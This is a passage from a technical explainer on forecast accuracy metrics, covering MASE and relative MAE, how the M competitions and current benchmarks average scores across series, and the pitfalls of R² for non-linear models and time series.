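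Hyndman and Koehler argued for MASE because every other measure they tried gave infinite or undefined values on at least one of their test series. MASE divides forecast errors by the average size of the changes in the historical data, which works better for series with a steady trend than dividing by the mean. It is undefined only if all the historical values are the same.

A MASE below or above 1 is only a rough sign that a method is better or worse than the naive forecast. The denominator measures naive forecast errors one step (or one season) ahead on old data, while the numerator may cover a much longer horizon. If sales follow a random walk, in which every change is pure chance, no method can be expected to beat the naive forecast. But the naive forecast's errors grow with the square root of the horizon, so its MASE averages about 2.4 over a 12-period test, and a planner who saw that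 figure might reject the best method available.

Relative MAE avoids this misreading. It divides a model's MAE by the MAE of a benchmark forecast on the same test periods, so 1 means the two were equally accurate. It needs enough test periods for the benchmark's error to be stable, and it fails if the benchmark's MAE is zero.

### Averaging the ratios

Davydenko and Fildes object to the way MASE combines series. If each series has the same number of test periods, the overall MASE is the arithmetic mean of the series' ratios of method error to naive error. Suppose a method halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios, ½ and 2, average 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than naive. If the method's error is the denominator instead, the ratios are 2 and ½, and the naive forecast looks 25% worse than the method.

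They recommend the geometric mean, for which ½ and 2 cancel out to give exactly 1. Their measure, AvgRelMAE, applies it to relative MAEs:

AvgRelMAE = exp[ Σ nᵢ ln(rᵢ) / Σ nᵢ ]

Here rᵢ is the relative MAE on series i, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for that series.

In one study, experts at a consumer goods manufacturer had adjusted software forecasts for 412 product series, and the measures disagreed about whether the adjustments helped. MAPE rose from 47.9% to 56.9%, while the average WAPE barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. But MASE improved from 0.96 to 0.90, and AvgRelMAE was 0.90, meaning that the adjustments cut the error by 10% on average. A company that relied on MAPE might therefore have stopped making the adjustments.

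Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* that the geometric mean doesn't estimate the expected score, and neither do average ranks or win rates. They compared a correct forecast distribution with one that was too narrow, using 100,000 simulated test sets and the pinball loss for the 90% quantile. With four observations per test set, the correct model had the lower average loss (0.35 against 0.36) but the worse average rank (1.59 against 1.41). Most short test sets contain no unusually high value, so the model that forecasts too low has the lower loss on most of them but a much higher loss on the rest. By 28 observations, the average rank favoured the correct model. For the 99% quantile, it still favoured the wrong model at 28 observations and favoured the correct one only at 100.

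The danger is smaller for MAE. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level, and its skewness in their simulation was 1.0, against 18.3 at the 99% level. Davydenko and Fildes also say that the bias in their own measure is usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series. The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean seems to depend mostly on what the average is for. A company can add up its costs across products, which calls for an arithmetic mean. Someone comparing models on river levels, website traffic and retail sales has no common cost to add up, and a geometric mean at least treats halving and doubling the error as equal and opposite changes.

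A separate problem with MASE is that its denominator is an estimate. Ebrahim and colleagues measured how much it varied in their simulated monthly series. With two years of data, the denominator is based on only 12 seasonal differences, and its standard deviation was 33% of its mean. A denominator that is a third too low turns a true MASE of 1.0 into 1.5, and one that is a third too high turns it into 0.75. With 200 observations, the standard deviation fell to 9% of the mean. For their other seasonal process, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length, so a longer history doesn't always help. Comparisons between models on the same series are affected much less, because both errors are divided by the same denominator.

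Scaled errors can become very large when the denominator is very small. If a spare part sold one unit in 100 weeks, the naive forecast's historical error averages about 0.02 units, so missing a single unit later gives a scaled error of about 50. A few such parts could outweigh thousands of ordinary products. Corani and colleagues list this as the main weakness of scaling by the naive error, although changing the scaling factor did not change which model they chose on real sales data.

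Scaled errors are also harder to explain. Managers can easily understand a WAPE of 12%, but they may need to be told that a MASE of 0.7 means the average error was 30% smaller than a one-step naive forecast's average error on the historical data. Davydenko and Fildes expect organisations to resist new measures, and they suggest the geometric mean of the percentage errors for those that insist on percentages. This works poorly for a slow-selling product, because one perfect forecast makes the whole score zero. Relative MAE is easier to explain, for example as "our forecasts were 30% closer than repeating last week's sales".

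### What the forecasting competitions chose

The Makridakis competitions rank entrants' forecasts of thousands of series, so the organisers have had to choose a way to average accuracy across series each time.

| Competition | Main metrics | How the organisers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | MAPE and MSE | Equal weight for every series and horizon |
| M3 (2000) | sMAPE, with median-based measures | Equal weight for every series and horizon |
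| M4 (2018) | Average of scaled sMAPE and scaled MASE | Per series first, then equal weight for every series |
| M5 (2020) | Weighted RMSSE | Per series first, then weights by dollar sales |

In the M3 competition, sMAPE replaced MAPE as the leading percentage error. Unlike MAPE, it gives the same score when the forecast and the actual value are swapped, which addressed a complaint Makridakis had made in 1993. Goodwin and Lawton had already published an objection to sMAPE by the time of M3, and Hyndman and Koehler later advised against every measure used in the M and M3 competitions.

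The M4 organisers kept sMAPE and added MASE. They divided a method's score on each metric by the score of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, then averaged the two ratios to get the overall weighted average (OWA). A method with an sMAPE 10% below the naive forecast's and a MASE 14% below would have an OWA of 0.88. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) explain that the organisers averaged the two metrics to settle the final order because sMAPE and MASE, though correlated at about 0.90, could still rank methods differently.

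Combining MASE and sMAPE was a compromise between critics, but it left entrants without a clear target because MASE rewards forecasting the median and sMAPE generally rewards a different forecast. The *fev-bench* paper (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that combining metrics with different optimal forecasts makes the objective ambiguous.

The organisers of the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast daily unit sales at Walmart, stopped using absolute and percentage errors and chose root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) instead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that many of the series are mostly zeros, so absolute errors would have favoured forecasts near zero. Percentage errors would have meant dividing by zero on days without sales, as would relative errors whenever the benchmark forecast was exactly right.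 RMSSE avoids both problems. The organisers computed its denominator only from a product's first sale onwards, so that the empty months before launch didn't shrink it.

They then weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the historical data, because a retailer gains most from accurate forecasts of the products that bring in the most money. A product with $10,000 of sales counts ten times as much as one with $1,000.

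The M5 weights made the single series of total sales count as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The 42,840 series were the same sales added up in 12 ways, from one total for ten stores in three states down to each combination of product and store, and each of these 12 levels had the same total weight. Makridakis and colleagues defend the equal weights because M5 did not serve one particular business decision, though they concede that no measure is perfect.

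### How current benchmarks average

Researchers now benchmark large pretrained forecasting models using MASE and a geometric mean. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally scored point forecasts by a median form of MAPE and whole distributions by CRPS, dividing both by the seasonal naive forecast's score. The two scores could differ sharply, as on web and cloud data, where an early version of TimesFM had a MAPE 2.37 times that of the seasonal naive forecast but a CRPS 2% lower.

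The maintainers later changed the leaderboard to MASE and a geometric mean, according to the file history on Hugging Face's *GIFT-Eval* page. *t0* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model of the same name, describes the current procedure. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon. For each task, evaluators divide the MASE of the model's median forecast by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. The better of the two *t0* models scores 0.687, so its errors are about 31% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's.

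The two divisions by a naive forecast serve different purposes. The first uses historical data to put the series within a task on one scale. The second uses the test data, so a score of 1 means the forecast is as accurate as the seasonal naive forecast at that horizon.

Shchur and colleagues use nearly the same recipe for fev-bench, which has 100 tasks. They call the result a skill score:

Skill = 1 − exp[ (1/R) Σ ln(Eᵣ / Bᵣ) ]

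R is the number of tasks, Eᵣ is the model's MASE on task r, and Bᵣ is the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task. A score of 0 means the model matches the seasonal naive forecast, and 1 means its forecasts are perfect. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one perfect or disastrous task can't dominate the score. They also checked that no task had a near-zero MASE denominator. When no ratio reaches those limits, the geometric mean ranks models the same way whichever forecast serves as the baseline, unlike an arithmetic mean of ratios.

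They also report win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model beats another, and acknowledge that these ignore the size of the win and change whenever someone adds a model. The fev-bench leaderboard covered 29 methods when *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported its results.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) scores point forecasts by WAPE instead of MASE and takes the same kind of geometric mean, with the plain naive forecast as the baseline. On a single series, dividing the model's score by the naive forecast's score gives the relative MAE with either metric, because the total sales cancel in WAPE and the historical scale cancels in MASE. The results differ when a task contains many series, because WAPE gives the most weight to large series, while MASE gives more weight to steady ones, whose naive errors are small.

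GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both give every task equal weight, which is itself a choice. GIFT-Eval draws its 97 tasks from 23 datasets, so some datasets count several times at different horizons, while quarterly and yearly data appear in one task each. For this reason, fev-bench avoids repeating a dataset at several horizons. A retailer whose revenue comes mostly from a few hundred products would learn more from M5's weights than from either benchmark's average.

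## R² and non-linear models

R² removes the units from an accuracy measure by dividing the squared errors by the variation in the data. People often read the result as a share, so that an R² of 0.9 means the model "explains 90% of the variance". This reading is wrong for nearly all forecasts, whether the model is linear or not, but that doesn't change how R² ranks models. Some researchers conclude from the problem with this reading that nobody should judge non-linear models by R², which would rule it out for neural networks and most other machine-learning methods used in forecasting.

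### Where "variance explained" comes from

The total variation in a series is the sum of the squared deviations from its mean, which is 8,408 for the shop's five sales figures. Each deviation has two parts, the forecast's error and the forecast's own distance from the mean:

yₜ − ȳ = (yₜ − ŷₜ) + (ŷₜ − ȳ)

Squaring both sides and adding up over all periods gives

Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² = Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + Σ(ŷₜ − ȳ)² + 2Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)(ŷₜ − ȳ)

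Statisticians call the first sum on the right the unexplained variation and the second the explained variation. The last is a cross term. If it is zero, the total variation is the sum of the other two, so the explained variation is a share of the total between 0 and 1.

Linear regression makes the cross term zero. Least squares fits a straight line, ŷ = a + bx, by choosing a and b to minimise the sum of squared errors. At the minimum, the derivatives of that sum with respect to a and b are zero, so the errors e satisfy Σe = 0 and Σex = 0. It follows that Σeŷ = aΣe + bΣex = 0, so the cross term is zero. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the result for any number of inputs.

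The least-squares line through the shop's five sales figures falls by 12.2 units per period. It explains 1,488.4 of the variation, or 17.7%, and leaves 6,919.6 unexplained. The two parts add up to the total variation, 8,408.

The argument requires a linear model with a constant, fitted by least squares and scored on the data it was fitted to. If any of these conditions fails, the cross term can be nonzero. Forecasters score models on test data, so the last condition fails even for an ordinary linear regression. For model A, the unexplained variation is 116 and the explained variation is 7,116. The remaining 1,176 is the cross term, which belongs to neither.

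Some non-linear models still split the total variation into explained and residual parts. If a curve has an adjustable constant and an adjustable multiplier, as in ŷ = a + b·exp(cx), least squares makes the residuals e satisfy Σe = 0 and Σeŷ = 0 on the data used for fitting. Other non-linear models don't guarantee this. According to *A Critical Review of Data Science Applications in Resource Recovery* (2023), some fields use another name for R² to discourage the "variance explained" reading. Biologists write "pseudo-R²", and hydrologists call the same formula the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

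### Competing definitions

When the explained and unexplained variation add up exactly to the total, three formulas give the same R²: one minus the unexplained share, the explained share, and the squared correlation between forecasts and actual values. All three give 0.177 for the straight line. For the shop's three models, the formulas give different values, and each ranks a different model first.

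| Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus unexplained / total | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.977 | A |
| Explained / total | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.945 | C |
| Squared correlation | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.981 | B |

Only the first formula measures how close the forecasts are to the actual values. The second measures how much the forecasts vary, and forecasts can vary a lot while being wrong. The third measures how closely a plot of forecasts against actual values follows a straight line, even if it isn't the line where the two are equal. Model B's forecasts are about 10% too low in four periods, but they rise and fall almost perfectly in step with sales.

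A more extreme forecaster might always forecast twice the actual value plus 10, so the shop would expect 210 units when it sells 100. The squared correlation is exactly 1, the explained "share" is 8.8, and the first formula gives −4.8.

Researchers have known about this confusion for decades. Kvålseth (1983), in *Note on the R2 measure of goodness of fit for nonlinear models*, warned of misleading results and explained how to calculate R² properly. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) reports that he later reviewed eight definitions and recommended the first formula, and it gives chemists the same advice.

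Published work still mixes up the two versions of R². In *Do you know your r2?*, Avdeef (2020) recalculated R² for his own published predictions of how well 28 drug-like compounds dissolve in water. The first formula gave 0.07 and the squared correlation gave 0.45. He had published 0.26, because his plotting software removed the average bias before calculating R². RMSE also changed with the choice of method, coming out as 1.34, 1.23 or 1.07.

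Readers can't tell from the symbol which formula an author used. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* (2025) writes r² for the squared correlation and R² for the first formula. But *R-squared and nonlinear regression*, a help page from the statistics software company GraphPad, describes a tradition of writing r² for linear regression and R² for multiple and non-linear regression.

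### The case for squared correlation

In *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2*, Christensen (2007) argues that squared correlation is the right way to extend R² to non-linear models. No prediction made from a given set of inputs can have a higher squared correlation with the actual values than the true average outcome for those inputs. He therefore treats the squared correlation as an estimate of a well-defined property of the model, and many other versions of R² do not estimate such a property.

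Kvålseth objected that forecasts can correlate highly with the actual values while being far from them. Christensen accepts this but considers it easy to fix. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts the actual values from the forecasts, then uses the line's output as the new forecast. For model B the line is 1.114 × forecast − 0.2, and the corrected forecasts are 100.05, 120.10, 80.00, 2.02 and 97.82, almost exactly what the shop sold. Someone who intends to make this correction has good reason to prefer model B, even though its RMSE is the worst of the three.

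The line is fitted to the actual sales, which a forecaster doesn't have when the forecast is due. Alexander and colleagues similarly object that a score from a line fitted to the test data is no longer a test. A company could estimate the line from its earlier forecasts and sales, which would work as long as the bias stayed the same. The company should then score the corrected forecasts on later data, using the first formula or RMSE. Christensen also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one population and says that correlated data, which include most time series, are harder to treat.

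For the rest of the section, R² again means the first formula.

### Nine S-shaped curves

Critics of R² for non-linear models often cite a simulation study by Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*. Spiess and Neumeyer started with data from a laboratory method that copies DNA over repeated cycles, in which the signal stays flat, climbs steeply and levels off. They fitted a three-parameter S-shaped curve to 26 points and treated it as the true curve. They then added random noise to it at six levels, from 0.1% to 4% of the data's range, generating 2,000 datasets at each level. Finally, they fitted nine S-shaped curves, including the true one, to every dataset.

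They judged the fits by adjusted R², which penalises extra parameters, and by the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which combines the likelihood of the data with a stronger penalty. With n data points and p parameters,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p)

The table compares the true curve with a wrong one that also has three parameters. Its values are averages over the 2,000 datasets at the second-lowest noise level. The standard error of the regression is the same as RMSE except that it divides by n − p instead of n.

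| Measure | True curve | Wrong curve |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 0.99998 | 0.99958 |
| Standard error of the regression | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| AICc (lower is better) | −124.1 | −46.3 |

The gap in AICc corresponds to an evidence ratio of more than 10¹⁶ in favour of the true curve, yet adjusted R² differs only in the fourth decimal place. Across the study, even when the evidence for one model over another was this strong, their adjusted R² values differed only in the third to fifth decimal place.

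Selecting by adjusted R² also often gave the wrong curve, usually one with more parameters than the true one. The next table shows how often selecting by each criterion gave the true curve at three of the noise levels.

| Criterion | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 43.4% | 47.9% | 34.9% |
| Residual variance | 42.9% | 47.0% | 33.4% |
| AICc | 82.4% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

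Spiess and Neumeyer conclude that R² is inappropriate for non-linear models and should ideally disappear from papers about them. GraphPad cites their study when it advises against comparing models by R², though its program, Prism, still reports R² as a check on repeated experiments. Minitab leaves it out for non-linear fits, and SAS labels it "Pseudo R2".

### Why the ranking survives

R² and RMSE are two forms of the same quantity. If s² is the average squared deviation of the actual values from their mean, then

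R² = 1 − RMSE²/s²

For model A, RMSE is 4.82 and s is 41.0, so R² is 1 − (4.82/41.0)² = 0.986. Since s is fixed for a given dataset, RMSE and R² always rank models in the same order, whether the forecasts come from a neural network or a straight line.

The formula also shows why the R² values crowd near 1. An RMSE of a tenth of s gives an R² of 0.99, and a hundredth of s gives 0.9999. Spiess and Neumeyer's figures imply that s was about 4.3, so even their noisiest data, with a noise level of 0.4, gave the true curve an R² of about 0.99. The values are high because the signal is strong and the noise is small, and a steep straight line would have the same effect.

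Linear regression can give a high R² even when a straight line is the wrong shape for the data. Christensen fits a straight line to measurements of air pressure and the boiling point of water and gets an R² of 0.992, although the errors follow an obvious curve. Adding a squared term raises R² only to 0.998. The model with the squared term still counts as linear regression because it remains a weighted sum.

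Even the evidence from AICc comes mostly from squared errors. For normally distributed errors, AICc is n times the logarithm of the MSE, plus a penalty for parameters and a constant. The two curves in the first table have the same number of parameters, so the penalties cancel. The wrong curve's squared error is about 19 times larger, and 26 × ln(19) is about 77, which is nearly the whole AICc gap of 78. R² contains the same information, but rounded to two decimals it is 1.00 for both curves. The difference is much easier to see in the standard errors, which are 0.087 for the wrong curve and 0.020 for the other. This is a good reason to report RMSE when models fit very closely.

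The preference for extra parameters is a separate problem that comes from scoring a curve on the data used to fit it. A more flexible curve can fit more of the noise. With 26 points, going from three parameters to five lowers the sum of squared errors by roughly 2/23, or 8.7%, on average, even if the two new parameters are useless. Adjusted R² selects the larger curve whenever the fall exceeds exactly that amount, so its choice is close to random when they are useless. AICc selects the larger curve only if the fall exceeds about a fifth.

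RMSE has the same weakness when analysts calculate it on the fitted data. The standard error of the regression doesn't escape either, because its square is the residual variance, and adjusted R² is one minus the residual variance divided by the sample variance of the data. The two must therefore rank curves identically. (The small differences between their rows in the table presumably come from the details of the calculation.)

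This makes it look odd to cite the study as a reason to use RMSE, as papers commonly do. For example, *Influence of moisture content, temperature, and time on free fatty acid* (2022), which models how palm oil spoils in storage, cites the finding against R² to justify using RMSE as its main criterion for non-linear models. It calculates RMSE by dividing the sum of squared errors by the number of observations minus the number of variables minus one, then taking the square root, which gives a standard error of the regression. Spiess and Neumeyer had found that this kind of measure picked the true curve no more often than adjusted R².

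Parameters that fit the noise in past data give no advantage on test data, because the noise in later observations is new. The second finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about choosing models by their fit to past data, but it gives little reason to avoid scoring forecasts with R² or RMSE.

Spiess and Neumeyer are more cautious in their mathematics than in their conclusion. In a supplement, *A re-evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, they accept that the first formula could serve to compare models, though they find its value hard to interpret. They reject only formulas based on the explained variation. In the main paper, they object that the total variation in a non-linear fit doesn't split exactly into explained and residual parts. But six of their nine curves have adjustable lower and upper levels, which amount to an adjustable constant and multiplier,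 so a least-squares fit of those curves does give an exact split.

### The case for R² over MAE and RMSE

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R² as the standard metric for regression in every scientific field. They argue that MAE, RMSE and MAPE have no upper limit, so you can't tell from one value whether a model is good. An RMSE of 0.7 could be excellent or terrible, whereas they consider an R² of 0.8 clearly very good whatever the scale of the data. They also value R² because it can be compared between a study that measures depression from 0 to 100 and one that measures it from 0 to 10.

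Judging an RMSE requires knowing something about the data, and R² also depends on the data, through their spread. Alexander and colleagues show a set of points with an R² of 0.49, then add more points with identical errors over a wider range. The fitted line and the RMSE stay the same, but R² rises to 0.79 even though the model is no more accurate at any point. They say that for a chemist, whether predicted melting points are off by 0.1°C or 100°C often matters more than other measures of fit. Chicco and colleagues also liken a positive R² to a percentage of correctness, which would make model B 95% correct despite its low forecasts.

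Their experiments exclude metrics without an upper limit, including MAE and RMSE, and compare R² only with sMAPE, in five constructed examples. In one, the actual values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 1 every time. sMAPE is a respectable 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, while R² is −0.35, which indicates a poor model. This is the conflict between the median and the mean again. The median of those values is 1, so no constant forecast has a lower MAE, but RMSE would rank the model below a forecast of the mean, just as R² does.

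They then apply three methods to the records of 615 people. Most were healthy, and the rest had hepatitis C, some of whom also had liver damage.

| Method | R² | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.756 | 0.361 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 1.808 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.283 | 0.197 | 1.840 |
| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.546 | 0.157 | 0.080 | 0.073 |

R², MSE and RMSE always rank models the same way on the same data, as Chicco and colleagues explain earlier in their paper. They still take the agreement of these three metrics, out of six, as evidence that R² is the most informative, although it adds no support beyond R²'s own ranking. MAE ranks the decision tree well ahead of linear regression, and nothing in the experiment shows that this ranking is wrong.

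The data are also a poor test of regression metrics, because the target is a diagnosis coded as a number. The distance between two diagnoses depends on the coding, so a different coding could change every score in the table. The coding probably also explains the very high sMAPEs. About 88% of the people were healthy, and if their code was 0, any positive prediction for them would score the maximum of 2. The second medical dataset, on obesity, has the same problem, because its target is a weight category.

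In *Public announcements and mask use during COVID-19 bridging regression and machine learning*, Heluo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network with linear regression on the daily shares of people wearing masks in Vienna in 2020. They cite Chicco and colleagues in favour of R² and Spiess and Neumeyer against it, and conclude that R² is inappropriate for judging the network's accuracy because the network is non-linear. They still report R² as a measure of explanatory power, defined as one minus the ratio of the model's MSE to the MSE of the mean.

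Heluo and colleagues find that the network scores better than the regression on most of their five metrics in each phase of the pandemic. Three of the five, MSE, RMSE and R², always rank models in the same order on the same data. If the network has the lower MSE on a set of days, it therefore scores better on a majority of the metrics, even if the regression has the lower MAE and sMAPE.

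## R² on time series

R² always compares forecasts with a flat line at the mean of the test data. This benchmark has two faults for time series. The mean is not known until the test period is over, so nobody could have used it as a forecast. And when the series has a trend, the flat line is far from the actual values at both ends of the test period, so even a crude one-step forecast can beat it.

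### The naive forecast on a trend

Suppose the actual values are 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 190, and the model is the naive forecast, which is always 10 behind. Its squared errors add up to 10 × 10² = 1,000. The mean of the actual values is 145, and their squared deviations from it add up to 8,250, so

R² = 1 − 1,000/8,250 = 0.88

This model is the naive forecast, so it has no skill beyond that baseline. It misses the rise of 10 per period, which is the only thing worth forecasting here. Yet most readers would take its R² of 0.88 to mean that the model is good.

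The score also depends on how long the test runs. If a series rises by the same amount in each of n test periods, the naive forecast has an R² of 1 − 12/(n² − 1), whatever the size of the rise.

| Test periods | MAE and RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.999 |

The forecaster does equally well in every row. Only the flat line gets worse, because the actual values lie further from their mean when the trend is longer.

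If the forecaster instead has to forecast all ten periods at the start, the naive forecast is 90 throughout, its errors grow from 10 to 100, and R² falls to −3.67. The test mean is therefore easy to beat when the forecaster sees each value before forecasting the next, but hard to beat when forecasting all ten periods at once without extrapolating the trend.

### Levels and changes

In Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction*, the economist James Hamilton regresses each month's value of the S&P 500 stock index on the previous month's, using data from 1953 to 2013. The adjusted R² is 0.997. When he rewrites the same model to predict the change in the index instead of its level, R² drops to almost zero. Both versions make the same forecasts, so their residuals are identical.

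R² for levels and R² for monthly changes differ only in the denominator. Hamilton's typical residual is about 25 points, or 625 when squared. In December 2013 the index reached 1,808 against a full-sample average of 459, a squared gap of about 1.82 million (the post mistakenly gives 182,000). With gaps that large in the denominator, any forecast near last month's value gets a very high R². Monthly changes vary far less than levels, so the same residuals give a much lower R².

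A series can have a high R² without a trend. The interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds ended the period not far from where it had been in the 1950s, yet a regression on its previous three values has an R² of 0.992 for the level and 0.136 for the change. These figures imply that the variance of the level was roughly a hundred times that of the monthly changes. Any series that moves slowly relative to its range will show a similar gap, including many prices and stock levels.

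One of Hamilton's readers fairly objected that the two values differ because the regressions describe different things, and that this is no fault of R². Last month's price is a good predictor of this month's, but the naive forecast already contains that information, so the R² for changes is the better guide to what a model adds. A value near zero need not mean the model has failed. If investors could tell that the index would be 100 points higher next month, they would buy now, and the price would rise at once.

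### The S&P 500 in 2026

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested whether neural networks could forecast the next day's closing value of the S&P 500. They trained on data from 2006 to 2021 and tested on 966 trading days up to July 2025. Instead of R², they reported the correlation between forecasts and actual values, whose square is one of the competing definitions of R². They note that on such data, any model that predicts close to the previous value often has a correlation above 0.99.

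| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Correlation | One minus MSE over naive MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Best neural network | 53.97 | 0.9972 | −0.03 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 | −0.06 |
| Worst neural network | 58.79 | 0.9967 | −0.22 |

The figures for the networks are averages over 30 training runs, and the last column is calculated from the RMSEs. No model had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. The worst network's RMSE is 11% higher than the naive forecast's, but their correlations differ only in the fourth decimal place. The squared correlations are 0.995 for the naive forecast and 0.993 for the worst network, so a paper on either model alone could report an R² of 0.99.

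Sitaula and Opitz also combined ten networks of each of their two best designs. The RMSE of these combinations came within a point of the naive forecast's, and the difference was not statistically significant. The networks therefore showed no gain over the naive forecast, but the result doesn't prove that they are worse.

They blame the impressive results in earlier work on three habits: smoothing the test prices before scoring, leaving out the naive forecast, and reporting only the best of many training runs. They estimate that together these habits can lower the reported RMSE from about 55 to 34. Using RMSE does not protect against any of them. In their own data, the best of 180 runs of the simplest networks had an RMSE of 52.99, just below the naive forecast's, although every one of those designs did worse than the naive forecast on average.

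### Negative values

On the data used to fit it, a least-squares regression with a constant can't have a negative R², because the fitting procedure could always have chosen the flat line. Test data give no such guarantee. For a model that forecasts a constant c in every period,

R² = −(c − ȳ)²/s²

where ȳ is the mean of the test data and s² their average squared deviation from it. Any constant other than the test mean itself therefore has a negative R².

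In the Minimize Regret blog post *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, Radtke forecasts the last twelve months of a classic series of airline passenger numbers, which has a strong upward trend. Forecasting the mean of the earlier data gives an R² of −8.24, which means the forecast was 2.9 (√8.24) standard deviations from the final year's average. The seasonal naive forecast has an R² of 0.54.

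R² can also be negative for the best possible forecast. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, a 2026 paper on forecasting investment, measures each series against the mean of just four quarterly test values. Four independent values lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, and their expected squared deviation from their own mean is only three quarters of the true variance. Across many series of pure noise, a forecaster who knew every true mean would therefore score about 1 − 1/0.75 = −0.33. With twelve test values, the score would be about −0.09.

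The paper acknowledges that the denominator of its R² uses information from the test set, and that this R² doesn't measure improvement on a baseline from the training data. Its argument depends on the 0.047 difference in R² between two model designs. A different baseline in the denominator would change the size of that difference but not its sign.

### Calm and volatile periods

Suppose weekly sales have a standard deviation of 6 units in a quiet quarter and 25 in a busy one, and a model's RMSE is 5 units in the quiet quarter and 7.9 in the busy one. Its R² is 0.31 in the quiet quarter and 0.90 in the busy one. A company that tracked the model by R² would conclude that it had improved, although its RMSE had grown by more than half. To reach an R² of 0.90 in the quiet quarter, the model would need an RMSE of 1.9, about a quarter of its RMSE in the busy quarter.

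Combining periods with different averages also distorts R². If sales average 100 in the first half of a test and 200 in the second, with a standard deviation of 6 in each half, a model that forecasts 100 and then 200 has an R² of zero in each half. Over the whole test its R² is 0.99, because the jump between the halves counts as variation the model predicted. Predicting the jump in advance would be a real achievement, but the 0.99 does not measure how well the model predicts weekly movements within either half.

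### R² as a skill score

These problems come from the flat line at the test mean, and a forecaster can replace it. Out-of-sample R² keeps the form of the formula but uses a stated benchmark forecast:

Out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the benchmark

Weather forecasters call this kind of measure a skill score. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) defines it in general as the improvement on the benchmark's loss divided by the improvement an optimal forecast would achieve. A perfect forecast has zero squared error, so for squared error this definition reduces to the formula above. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency used by hydrologists is the special case with the test mean as the benchmark.

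Calculating R² against a benchmark takes only the actual values and the two sets of forecasts, so it works for any model or for a planner's guess. A value of 0.2 means the model's MSE is 20% lower than the benchmark's.

Radtke's seasonal naive forecast of airline passengers shows how much the score depends on the benchmark. Its score against the training mean can be calculated from the two R² values in the post.

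| Benchmark | R² of the seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of the training data | 0.95 |
| Mean of the test data | 0.54 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 0 |

On a single test set, changing the benchmark changes each model's R² but not the ranking of the models. A fair benchmark is a forecast that the forecaster could have issued at the time and that is reasonably hard to beat. For a seasonal business, this is usually the seasonal naive forecast, which relative MAE and some versions of MASE also use.

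R² can also be calculated with absolute errors instead of squared ones. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) scores 487 one-step forecasts of returns both ways, using the historical average as the benchmark for each. On skewed data, the absolute version can be misleading, because a model that always forecasts the median could have a positive score without any ability to predict ups and downs.

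Radtke defends R² even when the benchmark is the test mean. Radtke argues that extra parameters don't automatically raise R² on test data, and that zero has a clear meaning because the test mean is unbiased and exactly predicts the total over the test period. A model that scores above zero has beaten a forecast made with hindsight. Radtke warns that when a series has little seasonality, scores can look very poor and any value above zero can seem impressive.

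Hamilton's warning and Radtke's defence apply to different tasks. The test mean is a demanding benchmark for forecasting a whole year at once, as Radtke does, but almost useless for forecasting a drifting series one month ahead, as Hamilton does.

### Jane Street's contest

The trading firm Jane Street chose R² for a $120,000 forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, but with zero as the benchmark. Entrants had until 13 January 2025 to submit their models. According to HKUST's *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting* (2024), a course sheet from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they received 79 anonymised features of market data and had to predict one of nine anonymised target series. Each observation had a weight w, and the score was

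R² = 1 − Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ wy²

A model that always forecast zero would score 0. Radtke's explanation is that zero is hard to beat as a forecast of financial returns, which are mostly noise. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) also uses zero as the benchmark, on the grounds that the historical average of a single stock's returns is a noisy estimate. A noisy benchmark has a higher MSE, which would raise the R² of every model compared with it. The study calculates R² for each of 23 years and takes the unweighted average, so the most turbulent years don't dominate the result.

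Multiplying out the squares in the contest's formula gives

R² = (2Σ wyŷ − Σ wŷ²) / Σ wy²

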